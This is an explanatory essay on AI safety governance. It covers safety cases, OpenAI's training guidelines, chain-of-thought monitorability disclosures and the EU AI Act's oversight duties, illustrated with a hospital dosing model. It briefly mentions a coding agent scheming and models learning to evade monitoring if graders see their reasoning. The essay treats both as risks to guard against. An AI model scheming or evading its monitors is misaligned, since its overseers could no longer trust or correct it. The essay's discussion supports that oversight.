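*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes such a context with an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use an AI coding agent to develop its software. It already has an adequate safety case for code written by people, so its safety team looks for new failures the agent could cause through mistakes or scheming. The risk of injury to its own and its customers' employees has to be very low, and damage from faulty code has to stay below $10 million.

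In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the guidelines:

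- Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring.
- Developers should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- Live monitoring should be able to alert a person and automatically pause a run.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so RobotCorp or a hospital could not use them to judge whether the finished model is safe for its purposes. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage, including release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

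The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, focuses more on keeping reasoning readable. In its January 2026 issue brief, it asks developers to publish monitorability tests, avoid training the chain of thought to look nice, prefer models that need written steps for long reasoning, and consider monitorability in design decisions. It notes that other considerations may override several of these recommendations. For example, rewarding a model for correct steps might make it safer but could also make its reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. Checking the steps after training, as the hospital would, avoids this conflict.

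In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026), Davies and Guest proposed that developers give qualified outsiders access to the reasoning and publish four indicators. These are naturalness (whether people can read the reasoning), faithfulness, detection (how much harmful behaviour the monitor catches) and uplift (how much reading the reasoning improves monitoring).

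Davies and Bearman's November 2026 update counts access as a fifth indicator and expands it to include details of the model's architecture. They checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. All three fully reported uplift but only partly reported the other four indicators, often covering a single kind of task or giving summaries instead of the full reasoning. Davies and Bearman conclude that it is feasible to report all five because at least one developer has reported each, but for most indicators that reporting was only partial.

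Better disclosure would help outsiders notice when models become harder to monitor, but it wouldn't oblige developers to act. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after reporting a substantial decline in monitorability. The indicators also mainly concern harmful behaviour, so a hospital would still have to find out for itself how often a monitor catches honest mistakes in hard cases.

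OpenAI has since suggested that the industry set shared capability thresholds and that developers show they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, but that OpenAI left open how the thresholds would be enforced. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

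### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on high-risk uses. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. It also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, a problem Carlucci and colleagues also describe in code review.

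These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date is for listed uses such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules. The Act sets no general maximum error rate, so providers still have to justify what level of accuracy is appropriate.

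Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic and systemic risks under EU and California law. A model could pass that assessment and still be unsuitable for choosing drug doses.

Carlucci and colleagues add that current AI regulation generally doesn't require developers to report whether their safeguards still work over time. They recommend publishing summary figures, such as how long it takes to respond to an alert, and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence to protect details an attacker could use.

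### Is it enough to check outcomes?

Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. Arguably, a hospital should judge a model the same way, by testing its answers and ignoring its reasoning. An advantage of this approach is that it works even if the written steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

Monitoring requires outcomes that people can observe and cases that resemble those in the trial. Many patients recover despite a slightly wrong dose, while others get worse despite the right one, so a hospital may learn little from each patient's outcome about whether the dose was right. Very low error rates are also impractical to verify, because showing that a model makes fewer than one error in a million cases takes about three million cases without an error.

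*Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) argues that researchers should study how medical models reason as well as how accurate they are. Reading the reasoning can reveal a faulty method before it causes a wrong answer. If a model proposes a drug dose and writes that the patient's kidneys are healthy when the record shows they are failing, a pharmacist has good reason to reject the proposal even if the dose happens to be right.

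A model's answers and its reasoning can also differ in quality. In *Intelligence without intuition*, a 2026 pilot study, five experts assessed three reasoning models on five physiotherapy cases. They judged the models competent or proficient overall but found weaknesses in logical coherence. With so few cases, the study can't show whether those weaknesses would lead to worse treatment.

Inspecting the reasoning is more useful for rejecting an answer than for accepting one. A clear mistake in an important step is enough reason to send the case to a person. If the steps look correct, the model may still have left out something that influenced its answer, or the reader may have missed an error. A convincing chain of thought is therefore not a good reason to let the model handle cases outside the range it was tested on.

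A hospital may not be able to read the full reasoning. Davies and Bearman want developers to share it with qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies, but they don't list ordinary customers. A hospital that sees only a summary can check its steps against the patient's record, but can't tell what the summary leaves out.
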